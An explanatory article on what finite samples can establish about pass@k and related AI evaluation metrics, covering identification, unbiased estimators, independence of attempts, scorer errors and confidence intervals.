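# What finite samples can and cannot establish about pass@k and similar evaluation metrics

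## Pass@k and the difference between imprecise and undetermined

Pass@k is the probability that an AI system succeeds in at least one of k independent attempts at a task, averaged over a set of tasks. Researchers use it mostly where a program can check the answer, such as by running tests on code or comparing a mathematical result with the known one. Pass@1 is the ordinary pass rate, while larger values of k show how much of the task set the system can solve given enough tries.

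Every attempt costs money, so evaluators often make a few attempts per task and then report a figure for many more. That figure can be wrong for two reasons. It may be imprecise because there is too little data, which more data of the same kind will fix. It may also be undetermined because the data fit several answers equally well, and then more data of the same kind will not help. An ordinary error bar describes only the imprecision.

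### From one task to many

An attempt (also called a sample, rollout or trial) is one independent run of the system on a task, which a scorer marks as a success or a failure. Each task has a success probability p, the chance that one attempt succeeds under a fixed prompt, sampling setting, resource limit and scorer. This probability measures how difficult the task is for one particular system. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) compares this to a school assignment, which has an intended difficulty but is harder for some students than for others.

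One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Averaging over tasks gives

pass@k = 1 − E[(1 − p)^k],

where E stands for the average over tasks. The part after the minus sign is the residual failure, R(k) = E[(1 − p)^k], the share of tasks one should expect to remain unsolved after k attempts. At large k it is often the more convenient quantity, since the interest then lies in the few tasks that are left.

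The formula applies only when attempts do not influence one another. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, explicitly exclude methods that learn from earlier failures, such as repairing code after reading the error message. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) points out that programming suits the metric partly because a failed program leaves the problem unchanged and the evaluator can pick out the working program afterwards.

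Some real values of p show how the average behaves. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's code-writing model Codex, print three programming tasks on which a single attempt succeeded with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Treating those three as a whole benchmark, the formula gives:

| k | Task with p = 0.9 | Task with p = 0.17 | Task with p = 0.005 | pass@k | R(k) |
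|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.170 | 0.005 | 0.358 | 0.642 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.845 | 0.049 | 0.631 | 0.369 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.394 | 0.798 | 0.202 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.002 |

By k = 100, nearly all the remaining failure comes from the hardest task. Estimating pass@100 here therefore requires knowing whether that task's p is 0.005, 0.0005 or zero, and a handful of attempts will rarely show which.

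The average success probability is also a poor guide to pass@k. These three tasks average 0.358. If each had that probability, pass@10 would be 0.988, but the true mixture gives 0.631. Pass@k depends on how success probabilities are distributed across tasks, which is called the difficulty distribution, F. In an example from Milletarì and Kundu, F assigns p = 0.2 to three quarters of the tasks and p = 0.8 to the rest. F describes differences between tasks, not uncertainty about a single task, and it changes if the task mix or the system changes.

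An evaluator observes F only through counts of successes, and tasks with p = 0.3 and p = 0.5 can each produce four successes in ten attempts.

### Where the metric came from and why people want large k

The metric began in work on turning pseudocode into programs. *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) reported the success rate at B, the fraction of programs for which its system found an accepted solution within B trials. With 100 trials per program, search raised the rate from 25.6% to 44.7%. The system started from the most probable translation and used compiler errors to decide what to try next, so the trials on a program were not independent draws and did not share a single p.

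Chen and colleagues credited the metric to that work and applied it to independent samples from a language model. On HumanEval, their set of 164 hand-written programming problems, Codex solved 28.8% with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. They generated 200 samples per problem and reported pass@k for k up to 100, so they estimated every reported value from more than k samples per problem.

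Later uses pushed k well past the number of attempts that people could practically run, partly because of interest in hard problems. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier experiments by Brown and colleagues in which success on mathematics and coding problems kept rising in a regular way as the number of attempts grew. If this pattern holds, a system with a low pass rate may still be very useful to somebody who can run it a thousand times and check the results. Measuring pass@k directly at large k takes many runs, since 10,000 attempts at each of 128 problems is 1.28 million runs. Kazdan and colleagues try to predict pass@k for k up to about 1,000 from roughly 1 to 100 attempts per problem.

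The same arithmetic applies when the "success" is something the developer wants to prevent. A prompt meant to extract dangerous instructions may fail nearly every time and still work once in ten thousand tries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Among other risks, they forecast the chance of at least one bad output when many different queries each get a single response. Pass@k concerns repeated attempts at the same task, but both measures depend on per-query probabilities too small to show up in a short test.

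A third use is to find out how training changed a model. The gap between pass@1 and pass@k reflects solutions that the model can produce but does not produce consistently. Milletarì and Kundu compared a model before and after reinforcement fine-tuning (further training that rewards successful outcomes) on about 500 business tasks. The mean pass rate rose by 4 to 15 percentage points in all five business areas, but the confidence intervals for the overall difference in pass@5 and pass@20 included zero. They interpret this to mean that training mostly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) examines the more worrying case, in which training raises pass@1 but lowers pass@256.

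### The target, the rule and the number

Papers use the name pass@k for a target quantity, for the estimator of that quantity, and for the estimate it produces. Much confusion comes from failing to distinguish these. The target is 1 − E[(1 − p)^k]. It depends on the system and the tasks, and it has a definite value for every k, including values of k that nobody has run. The estimator is a rule for calculating a number from recorded successes and failures. The estimate is the number calculated from one evaluation, and it would probably differ if the evaluator repeated the evaluation.

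Suppose an evaluator makes 20 attempts at the Codex task with p = 0.005 to estimate its pass@20, which is 1 − 0.995^20, or about 0.095. The obvious rule is to record 1 if any attempt succeeds and 0 otherwise. This rule returns 0 in roughly nine evaluations out of ten. Its expected value is exactly right, but no single estimate is close to 0.095. The rule is therefore nearly useless for one task, but over several hundred tasks the errors largely cancel and it estimates the average pass@20 reasonably well.

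An estimate of zero is therefore weak evidence of impossibility. Milletarì and Kundu note that a task with no recorded success gets an estimate of zero for every k the standard rule can handle, and that this does not establish that p is zero.

Notation for pass@k has not always distinguished the population quantity from its estimate. Chen and colleagues wrote a single formula, with pass@k on the left and the counts of recorded successes on the right. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* gives one formula for the population quantity and another, with a hat over the name, for the estimate from 256 samples per problem. Separate formulas are better because a single formula hides the question of whether the recorded attempts provide any information about the target.

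### Sampling error and identification

Sampling error is the uncertainty that comes from having a limited number of tasks and attempts, and it shrinks as the evaluator collects more of the same data. Suppose each task gets one attempt and about half of the attempts succeed. With 100 randomly chosen tasks, the standard error of the pass rate, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the true value, is 0.05. With 10,000 tasks, it is 0.005.

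Identification concerns what would remain unknown if that process ran to its end. A quantity is identified if only one value of it is compatible with the distribution of the observable data. One can check this by assuming there is no sampling error. *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* (2026), a statistics paper about carrying results from a few experimental sites over to a new one, begins by treating the average outcomes at the original sites as known. It then examines what they imply for the new site before considering sample size.

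The same exercise works for pass@2. Suppose there are unlimited tasks, each task gets one attempt, and exactly half of the attempts succeed. At least two difficulty distributions would produce this result. In the first, every task has a success probability of p = 0.5. In the second, the system always solves half the tasks (p = 1) and never solves the other half (p = 0).

| | Every task has p = 0.5 | Half have p = 1, half have p = 0 |
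|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| pass@2 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| pass@10 | 0.999 | 0.5 |
| Share of tasks with 0, 1 and 2 successes in two attempts | 25%, 50%, 25% | 50%, 0%, 50% |

With coin-toss tasks, a second attempt solves half of the tasks that the first attempt failed, so pass@2 is 1 − 0.5², or 0.75. Pass@2 stays at 0.5 on the split set because a second attempt solves none of the tasks that the first one failed. By k = 10, the system with coin-toss tasks solves nearly all of them, while the system with the split set still fails on half.

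Yet one-attempt data have the same distribution in both cases. An evaluator who draws a task at random and tries it once sees a success with probability 0.5 either way, and each newly drawn task is an independent repeat. A million more tasks at one attempt each would estimate pass@1 to three decimal places but would not help determine pass@2. No statistical test could tell the two difficulty distributions apart, because both give the data the same distribution. Other difficulty distributions would do so too. For example, if half the tasks have p = 0.8 and half have p = 0.2, the pass rate is again 0.5 and pass@2 is 0.66.

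A second attempt per task can distinguish the coin-toss tasks from the split set. One success and one failure on the same task rule out the split set, where every task either always succeeds or always fails. If the tasks are coin tosses, each has a 50% chance of giving this mixed result, and the chance that none of ten tasks does is about one in a thousand. Two attempts on each of ten tasks will therefore nearly always distinguish the two cases, which one attempt on each of a million tasks cannot do. The evaluator has to record which attempts belong to the same task, because the test compares attempts within a task.

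Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, state that more tasks make the observed counts more precise, but only more attempts per task enlarge the set of things those counts identify, so neither substitutes for the other. With n attempts per task, the counts identify pass@k up to k = n but not, in general, for larger k. For example, two attempts per task identify pass@2 but can leave pass@3 undetermined.

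### What an assumption adds

Anyone who must give a figure for pass@2 from one-attempt data alone has to add a modelling assumption, which is whatever the analyst uses to choose between cases that the data leave open. Assuming that all tasks are equally hard gives 0.75, while assuming that the system either can do a task or cannot gives 0.5. The models used in practice are less crude, usually a smooth family of shapes for F, but the analyst is still using them to choose between cases that the data leave open.

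Once an analyst assumes how difficulty varies across tasks, standard methods will produce a confidence interval for pass@k. Suppose a model attempts a million tasks once each and solves half of them. An analyst who assumes that all the tasks are equally difficult will report a pass@2 of 0.75, with a 95% interval of about ±0.001. An analyst who assumes that the model always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest will report 0.5, also ±0.001. Both calculate correctly from the same data, but their intervals are far apart because each interval covers only sampling error under its assumption, not the possibility that the assumption is false.

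Assumptions can still be reasonable. An evaluator who knows that a system always returns the same answer to a given prompt has good grounds for choosing the split, and experience with similar tasks may support some other shape for F. But that support has to come from outside the one-attempt results, either from knowledge of the system or from further attempts at the same tasks.

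## Defining the target and the sampling plan

The formula 1 − E[(1 − p)^k] has a definite value only after an evaluator has decided which tasks to average over, which system to test and what counts as a success. It also requires the attempts at a task to be independent and have the same p. These choices are easy to make before the first attempt but often impossible to correct later, because a table of successes and failures does not record them.

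### Which tasks the claim covers

A pass@k figure can describe the tasks in a benchmark or a larger population that those tasks represent. "The system solves 80% of these 500 bugs within ten attempts" describes only the benchmark. Extending the claim to "bugs like these" means treating the 500 bugs as random draws from a larger population.

Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks, with success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, and made 20 attempts at each. The mean pass rate was 0.4825. As an estimate for those 20 tasks alone, it has a standard error of about 0.02. As an estimate for the wider population of tasks, it has a standard error of 0.073, because another 20 tasks could have been easier or harder. More attempts at the same tasks would shrink the first standard error towards zero but leave most of the second. Treating the 400 attempts as 400 separate tasks gives a standard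 error of 0.025, which is wrong for both targets. *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026), a study of automated theorem proving, avoids this mistake by resampling whole problems along with all their attempts.

Treating a benchmark's tasks as a random sample is itself an assumption. Benchmark developers often choose tasks deliberately or take several from one source, and Milletarì and Kundu warn that such tasks may need a different sampling model. They add that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative task mix. Suppose 80% of a benchmark's tasks are easy (p = 0.8) and 20% are hard (p = 0.02), while in real work the proportions are reversed. Pass@10 is 0.84 on the benchmark and 0.35 in real work. A thousand attempts per task would give more precise estimates of each p and of the benchmark's pass@10, but would not show how common hard tasks are in real work. An evaluator who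 knows the real mix can reweight the tasks to match it, unless the benchmark lacks some kind of task altogether.

Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, prove that finite testing cannot in general certify a claim about every case, such as "this system adds correctly", without some known structure linking the system to the tasks. All of the system's errors may lie in a small set of untested cases. Random sampling supports claims about average performance, but only for the distribution that the evaluator sampled.

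Even for a fixed benchmark, the target depends on the version and the tasks included. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical computer tasks, removed tasks that had become too easy and repaired others, so its pass@k is a different target from that of version 3.0. Omitting tasks from a run also changes the target. The research organisation Epoch AI notes that, because of infrastructure failures, OpenAI evaluated its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. If the missing tasks are harder than average, leaving them out raises the score. Under the protocol in *ThunderSync* (2026), an evaluation is incomplete if a task stays unavailable, and the evaluator may not drop that task from the denominator.

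### The system that p belongs to

A success probability p is a property of the whole pipeline, which includes the model, the prompt, the temperature (which controls how random the output is), the token limit, the parser that extracts the answer, and the scorer. For an agent, the pipeline also includes the harness, or scaffold, which is the software that runs the model and gives it tools. Changing any of these can change p on some tasks, and therefore the target.

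Epoch AI compared four public codebases for GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of 198 questions. All four worded the prompt differently, and their default temperatures ranged from 0 to 1. In its own runs of one model, Epoch AI got average scores between 74% and 80% with different prompts and temperatures, but repeated runs with identical settings varied about as much. Switching the scaffold had a larger effect, changing SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

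Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports an experiment that kept the Claude model, harness and Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks the same and varied only the computing resources. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no resource cap than when the system killed any run that exceeded the recommended allocation. Fewer crashes explain only part of this difference. Between three times the recommended allocation and no cap, infrastructure errors fell by 1.6 percentage points but success rose by almost 4, because agents could use approaches that needed more memory. On one task, some models begin by installing a large set of software packages and, under tight limits, run out of memory before writing any solution. If a model always starts that way, p is zero under those limits and more attempts will not help.

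Harness effects can be much larger. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the same model at the same reasoning effort scored 62.7% with one harness and 98.6% with another. These are not pass@k values, because the benchmark scores how efficiently a system acts, but they show that a model's name alone does not adequately specify the system being evaluated.

Settings that hardly affect pass@1 can greatly change pass@k at large k. If a new prompt raises p on a hard task from 0.001 to 0.005, pass@1 rises by 0.4 percentage points and pass@100 by about 30. Temperature matters in particular because a model that always gives the same answer gains nothing from another attempt. But setting it to zero does not make an agent fully repeatable. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified and found standard deviations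 above 1.5 percentage points in single-run pass@1 even at temperature zero. If an evaluator picks the best temperature separately for each k, the resulting curve does not describe any single pipeline.

### Fresh attempts with a constant p

*Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, states the independence condition for a related metric, the chance that all k attempts succeed. The attempts must be independent and identically distributed, with a constant p, given the task and a fixed configuration. Because the condition applies within each task, it allows two attempts at the same task to tend to agree across a whole benchmark, where attempts at an easy task often both succeed and attempts at a hard task often both fail. The difficulty distribution F already accounts for that agreement. The assumption fails only if attempts at a single task influence one another or share some temporary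 condition.

*ThunderSync* gives a good example of a protocol. Each attempt resets the environment and the agent's history, and no attempt receives a solution or scorer feedback from an earlier one.

An agent that remembers its earlier errors, or repairs its earlier program, has a different p on its second attempt. Its success rate within k attempts may be what a user cares about, but it is a different target from pass@k with independent attempts. *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* calls it sequential pass@k and measures it as the share of runs that succeed within their first k attempts. The paper uses the standard estimator only for independent attempts, which an evaluator can regroup in any order, unlike repairs that depend on earlier attempts.

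If a service caches its first answer and returns it on every repeat, ten calls amount to one attempt. A task with p = 0.17 has a pass@10 of 0.845, but ten cached calls produce a success only 17% of the time. Every task will then have either zero or ten successes, exactly as if the system always solved some tasks and never solved the others.

Partial dependence is harder to handle. *UpSkill* (2026) gives a rule, which it describes as crude, that k attempts are worth about k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two attempts. With ρ = 0.1, 100 attempts count as about nine, and even an unlimited number count as only ten. The correlation between pairs does not determine the chance that all k attempts fail, so the rule is better used to warn about dependence than to correct an estimate for it.

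Attempts can also share an environment. A file left by one attempt may help or break the next, and a busy server may slow a whole batch. Anthropic reports anecdotally that pass rates fluctuate with the time of day. Suppose that p is 0.05 in busy hours and 0.35 in quiet hours, and that each kind makes up half the day. Ten attempts at separate random times each succeed with probability 0.2, so pass@10 is 0.89. Ten attempts within the same hour give only 0.69 on average. The formula therefore holds if attempts are spread over random times, with p averaged over times of day.

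| Possible link between attempts | What an evaluator can check |
|---|---|
| Memory or self-repair | Does the success rate change with the attempt number? Do transcripts contain earlier errors or notes? |
| Cached answers | Are long outputs identical word for word despite random sampling? Do repeat calls return unusually fast? |
| Leftover files or processes | Does the environment match the original snapshot at the start of each attempt? |
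| Changing server conditions | Do attempts at the same task agree more within a batch than between batches? |

The last check is possible only if the evaluator splits each task's attempts over several batches. Otherwise the evaluator can't tell whether attempts failed because the task is hard or because conditions were temporarily bad when they ran. Checks on success rates also reveal little about tasks that are almost never solved, so for those the evaluator has to rely on transcripts and environment records.

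Another error is to count things that are not attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes code that enters the test results for one submitted program into the pass@k estimator as separate attempts. The estimator calculates the share of all groups of k recorded attempts that contain at least one success. If a program passes four of its ten tests, nearly every group of five tests contains a pass, so "pass@5" is 0.976. A program that passes two of five tests scores 1.000, because the only group of five contains both passes. Both programs failed their tasks, so each is one unsuccessful attempt, and one attempt is too few to estimate pass@5 directly.

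In a simulated benchmark with eight attempts per task, Jiang and colleagues found that the mistaken calculation gave three agents scores of 0.96 to 0.98, while the correct one gave 0.00 to 0.13. Because the agents were simulated, this result shows how large the error can be, but not how much it affects published scores. Their corrected metric, which they call reliability@k, is pass@k with attempts counted properly.

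### What counts as success when k is large

A scorer that rarely makes mistakes on single attempts can still inflate measured pass@k when k is large. Suppose a system cannot do a task, but the scorer accepts one wrong answer in a thousand. The chance of at least one false success is about 10% after 100 attempts and 63% after 1,000. As k grows, measured pass@k approaches 1 on every task where the scorer might accept a wrong answer.

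Lucky guesses cause a similar problem even when the scorer is perfect. *Keep Guessing?* (Yona, Honovich and colleagues, 2025) compared several language models with a guessing baseline on 128 problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark, using 1,000 recorded answers per problem from each model. The baseline ignores the question and guesses the k most common answers in the benchmark's training set. Integers make up 85% of the top 100 answers and 49% of the top 1,000. The study also tested a mixture that takes ten answers from the model and fills the remaining k − 10 with common answers.

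At k = 1,000, sampling from Llama-3-70B-Instruct solved 97% of the problems. The mixture solved 91% and guessing alone solved 73%. All the Pythia models, an older and weaker family, did worse than guessing. Yona and colleagues then read ten Pythia-12B solutions with correct final answers and found faulty reasoning in nine. They contrast this with an earlier check of 105 correct solutions by Llama-3-8B-Instruct on easier problems, where more than 90% of the solutions had valid reasoning.

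Given these numbers, a high pass@1,000 on this benchmark is weak evidence of mathematical ability. The tested models are old, but the problem comes from the benchmark's short list of likely answers, so it also applies to newer models. The numbers do not mean that 73 of Llama's 97 points came from luck, because the baseline uses the training answers directly and never repeats a guess, whereas a model often does. Yona and colleagues suggest reporting the share of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score that the model closes, (model − baseline) / (1 − baseline), which is 0.89 for the Llama result.

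Whether a lucky answer should count depends on the claim the evaluation is meant to support. A programmer with a thorough test suite can use any program that passes, however the model arrived at it. Someone who wants to know whether a model can do mathematics should not count a correct guess, and a user without the answer key could not pick that guess out of a thousand samples.

Scorers also reject correct solutions. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that when a frontier model never succeeds in 100 attempts, the usual cause is a broken task. For example, a task may ask for a script without specifying where to save it, while the tests check only one location. A reference solution that passes the scorer shows that success is possible. An evaluator can look for false positives by reading the accepted solutions on tasks with only one or two successes, because those successes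 matter most for pass@k at large k.

### How many attempts each task gets

The simplest plan fixes in advance the same number of attempts, n, for every task. The number of successes on a task then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. Milletarì and Kundu use this model. The number of attempts may also vary by task if the evaluator sets it beforehand, though five attempts at a task can't be used to estimate pass@10 directly.

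The data model changes when the number of attempts depends on the results. Suppose an evaluator makes up to two attempts at a task with p = 0.5 and stops after a success. Half the time the first attempt succeeds and the observed success rate is 1. A quarter of the time the second succeeds and the rate is 0.5, and otherwise it is 0. The average is 0.625, above the true 0.5. The chance of solving the task within two attempts is still 0.75, the correct pass@2, so the data remain useful if the analysis accounts for the stopping rule. The same applies when the evaluator makes extra attempts at tasks that look hard.

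Reruns can introduce this dependence by accident. *ThunderSync* allows a rerun only after an infrastructure fault and counts agent mistakes, refusals and exhausted budgets as failures. Infrastructure faults and agent mistakes can be hard to distinguish, since an agent may crash its own container by using too much memory. Suppose 100 attempts give 50 successes, 44 ordinary failures and six such crashes. Counting the crashes as failures gives a pass rate of 50%, while rerunning each one until it finishes would raise the expected rate to about 53%. The evaluator therefore has to decide before the first attempt which faults justify a rerun.

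## Estimating pass@k directly when k is at most n

An evaluator who has made at least k attempts at every task can estimate pass@k without assuming anything about F. The estimate is the share of groups of k recorded attempts that contain at least one success.

### Counting groups of attempts

Suppose a system makes n = 8 attempts at a task and c = 2 of them succeed. The evaluator could estimate pass@4 by checking whether any of the first four attempts succeeded, but any other four would work equally well because the attempts are independent and share the same p. There are 70 ways to choose four attempts from the eight, and 15 of these groups come entirely from the six failures. The estimate of pass@4 is the share of groups with at least one success, which is 55/70, or 0.786.

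Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a. The general rule, which Chen and colleagues introduced with Codex, is

estimate of pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

If fewer than k attempts failed, every group of k attempts contains a success and the estimate is 1. For a benchmark, the evaluator calculates the estimate for each task and then averages them.

The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repeated evaluations equals the true value. All k attempts in any given group fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Groups overlap, so their results are not independent, but the expected share of groups that fail is still exactly (1 − p)^k, because the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values even without independence.

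Chen and colleagues prove the same thing by algebra. The count c follows a binomial distribution, so the expected share of failing groups is

Σ [C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)] × C(n, c) p^c (1 − p)^(n − c),

summed over c from 0 to n − k. The product C(n, c) × C(n − c, k) equals C(n, k) × C(n − k, c), because both count the ways to pick c successes and k separate failures from n attempts. Substituting this and taking (1 − p)^k outside the sum leaves

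(1 − p)^k × Σ C(n − k, c) p^c (1 − p)^(n − k − c).

The remaining sum is the total probability of a binomial distribution with n − k attempts, so it equals 1. The proof requires n to be at least k. For larger k, no function of c is an unbiased estimator of pass@k for every p.

Calculating the formula literally can go wrong on a computer. C(200, 100) has 59 digits, and C(10,000, 5,000) has more than 3,000, far beyond what an ordinary floating-point number can hold. Chen and colleagues therefore multiply the expression out term by term. *Large Language Models Meet NL2Code* (2022), a survey of code-writing models, prints the product form:

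1 − ∏ (1 − k/i), with i running from n − c + 1 to n.

In the example, i takes the values 7 and 8, so the product is 3/7 × 4/8, which is again 0.214. When at least k attempts failed, every factor lies between 0 and 1, so the product can't overflow.

### Why the simpler formula is too low

A more obvious method, called a plug-in estimate, is to substitute c/n for p in the definition, which gives 1 − (1 − c/n)^k. With two successes in eight samples, the plug-in estimate of pass@4 is 0.684, compared with the unbiased estimate of 0.786.

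The unbiased rule draws the four attempts without replacement, so the chance of four failures is 6/8 × 5/7 × 4/6 × 3/5. The plug-in rule draws them with replacement, so the chance is (6/8)⁴. It can count the same failed attempt several times, and Milletarì and Kundu point out that reusing a recorded run is not the same as getting a fresh result.

For a task with p = 0.25, the plug-in gives the true pass@4 of 0.684 only when two of the eight attempts succeed. The number of successes varies, so the table shows every count the task can produce.

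| Successes in 8 attempts | Probability if p = 0.25 | Unbiased estimate of pass@4 | Plug-in estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.267 | 0.500 | 0.414 |
| 2 | 0.311 | 0.786 | 0.684 |
| 3 | 0.208 | 0.929 | 0.847 |
| 4 | 0.087 | 0.986 | 0.938 |
| 5 or more | 0.027 | 1.000 | 0.980 or more |
| Average | | 0.684 | 0.607 |

The plug-in is too low on average because (1 − x)^k is a convex function of x, which falls steeply at first and then flattens out. When c/n is below p, it raises the calculated chance of failure by more than a c/n equally far above p lowers it. So although the errors in c/n average to zero, the calculated chance of failure is too high on average. At k = 1 the function is a straight line, so there is no bias.

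This bias shrinks slowly as attempts are added. In the example, increasing the attempts from eight to 80 raises the average plug-in estimate from 0.607 to 0.676. Chen and colleagues found that a gap remains even when n is more than five times k. With p = 0.1, k = 10 and n = 50, the true value is 0.651 and the plug-in estimate averages about 0.617. Two laboratories testing the same system could therefore report different scores only because one made more attempts.

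On a single task, the plug-in estimate is about as accurate as the unbiased one. With p = 0.25 and eight attempts, its root-mean-square error for pass@4 is 0.283, compared with 0.287 for the unbiased estimate. Averaging over 100 such tasks reduces the unbiased estimate's standard error to 0.029, but the plug-in estimate is still 0.076 too low on average.

Applying the plug-in to the whole benchmark's pass rate causes the opposite error, as in the earlier example of three Codex tasks. Both errors come from the same curvature. Pooling leaves out real differences between tasks, while the task-by-task plug-in adds spurious ones because each c/n is noisy.

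### Why precision suffers when k is close to n

When k = n, the only group contains all the attempts, so the estimator records 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise. Kulal and colleagues used this rule. It ignores most of the data, since a task with one success in eight attempts counts the same as a task with eight successes.

Milletarì and Kundu derive an exact variance for every k by looking at how much the groups overlap. Pick two groups of k at random from the n attempts, and let P(r) be the probability that they share exactly r attempts. Together they contain 2k − r different attempts, so both groups fail with probability (1 − p)^(2k − r). If they shared nothing, that probability would be (1 − p)^(2k). The variance is the average difference:

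variance = Σ P(r) × [(1 − p)^(2k − r) − (1 − p)^(2k)], summed over r from 1 to k.

At k = 1, two groups coincide with probability 1/n, and the formula reduces to the familiar p(1 − p)/n. At k = n the two groups are always identical, which gives

variance = (1 − p)^n − (1 − p)^(2n).

Kazdan and colleagues derive these two extreme cases separately. For the task with p = 0.25 and eight attempts, the standard deviation of the estimate is 0.15 at k = 1, 0.29 at k = 4 and 0.30 at k = 8.

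The variance at k = n is largest when the system has an even chance of solving the task within n attempts. With eight attempts, that happens at p = 0.083, where the variance is 0.25. Making 16 attempts and estimating pass@8 from them cuts the variance to 0.105. Splitting the 16 attempts into two non-overlapping groups of eight would halve it to 0.125, so including the overlapping groups reduces it a little further.

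A single lucky success on an otherwise unsolved task also raises the estimate more when k is large. On a benchmark of 30 tasks with eight attempts each, one such success raises estimated pass@1 by 0.4 percentage points and estimated pass@8 by 3.3 points.

### A smooth curve is not many observations

Evaluators often plot estimated pass@k for every k from 1 to n. The plot looks like a set of measurements that all agree, but Kazdan and colleagues show that, for a task with some successes and some failures, the estimates at different k are all functions of the single count c. With eight attempts, these are the curves for one, two and three successes:

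| k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One success | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Two successes | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Three successes | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If one failed attempt had succeeded, the whole curve would have moved up a row. With p = 0.25, the estimate of pass@4 has a correlation of 0.99 with the estimate of pass@5 across repeated evaluations, and 0.80 with the estimate of pass@8.

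The curve is smooth because of how it is calculated. If the n attempts are put in random order, the step from k to k + 1 is the probability that the first success falls in position k + 1, which never grows as k increases. Each task's curve therefore rises and flattens whatever the data are, and so does the benchmark's curve, which is their average. This would be true even if a scorer assigned passes at random.

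This matters most when fitting a line to the curve to extrapolate it. Ordinary least-squares regression assumes that the points have independent errors with equal variance. Kazdan and colleagues object that neither assumption holds here, so the usual measures of fit greatly overstate how well the data support the line.

### Differences between tasks and noise within tasks

For pass@1, a short derivation shows where the uncertainty in a benchmark score comes from. Suppose the evaluator draws N tasks at random and makes n attempts at each. A task's observed pass rate is its true p plus an error from the limited number of attempts. Across tasks, p has some variance, τ². For a given p, the error has variance p(1 − p)/n and averages zero, so it is uncorrelated with p and the two variances add. Averaging over N independent tasks divides the total by N:

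variance of the mean pass rate = τ²/N + E[p(1 − p)]/(nN).

The first term reflects differences between tasks and shrinks only with more tasks. The second reflects noise within tasks and shrinks with more tasks or more attempts per task. Milletarì and Kundu, who give this split, note that the first term disappears if all tasks are equally hard. It also disappears if the claim covers only the benchmark's own tasks.

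The same split holds for pass@k, except that 1 − (1 − p)^k replaces p and the overlap formula gives the noise within tasks. The next table compares three ways to allocate 2,000 attempts when success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the claim is about the wider population of tasks.

| Plan | Standard error of pass@1 | Standard error of pass@4 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, 20 attempts each | 0.030 | 0.029 |
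| 500 tasks, 4 attempts each | 0.016 | 0.018 |
| 2,000 tasks, 1 attempt each | 0.011 | No direct estimate |

Spreading the budget over more tasks makes the overall estimates of both metrics more precise, even though each task's estimate of pass@4 is noisiest with only four attempts. However, n cannot fall below k. If we only want to measure performance on the 100 tasks themselves, the first plan's standard errors fall to about 0.009 for pass@1 and 0.011 for pass@4.

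When the claim is about a wider population of tasks, the evaluator does not need to estimate the two terms separately. The standard error is the standard deviation of the N per-task pass@k estimates divided by √N. Those estimates already vary because of both differences between tasks and attempt noise, so adding a separate term for attempt noise would count it twice.

### Choosing an interval

The usual 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent observations are approximately normally distributed. A bootstrap interval is instead based on the spread of estimates recalculated from many resamples of the data.

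A bootstrap for pass@k should resample whole tasks, along with their success counts. Resampling the attempts within a task centres the results on the plug-in value, even though every calculation uses the unbiased formula. For example, a task with two successes in eight attempts yields new counts as if p were 0.25, and the unbiased estimates of pass@4 from those counts average 0.684. Resampling attempts also never produces a success for a task that had none.

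Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how often different intervals contain the true value on small benchmarks. They simulated benchmarks of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions with known success rates, 80,000 datasets in all, and repeated this five times. Both normal and bootstrap intervals contained the true value too rarely. Even with 100 questions, the 95% normal interval contained it only 92.5% of the time.

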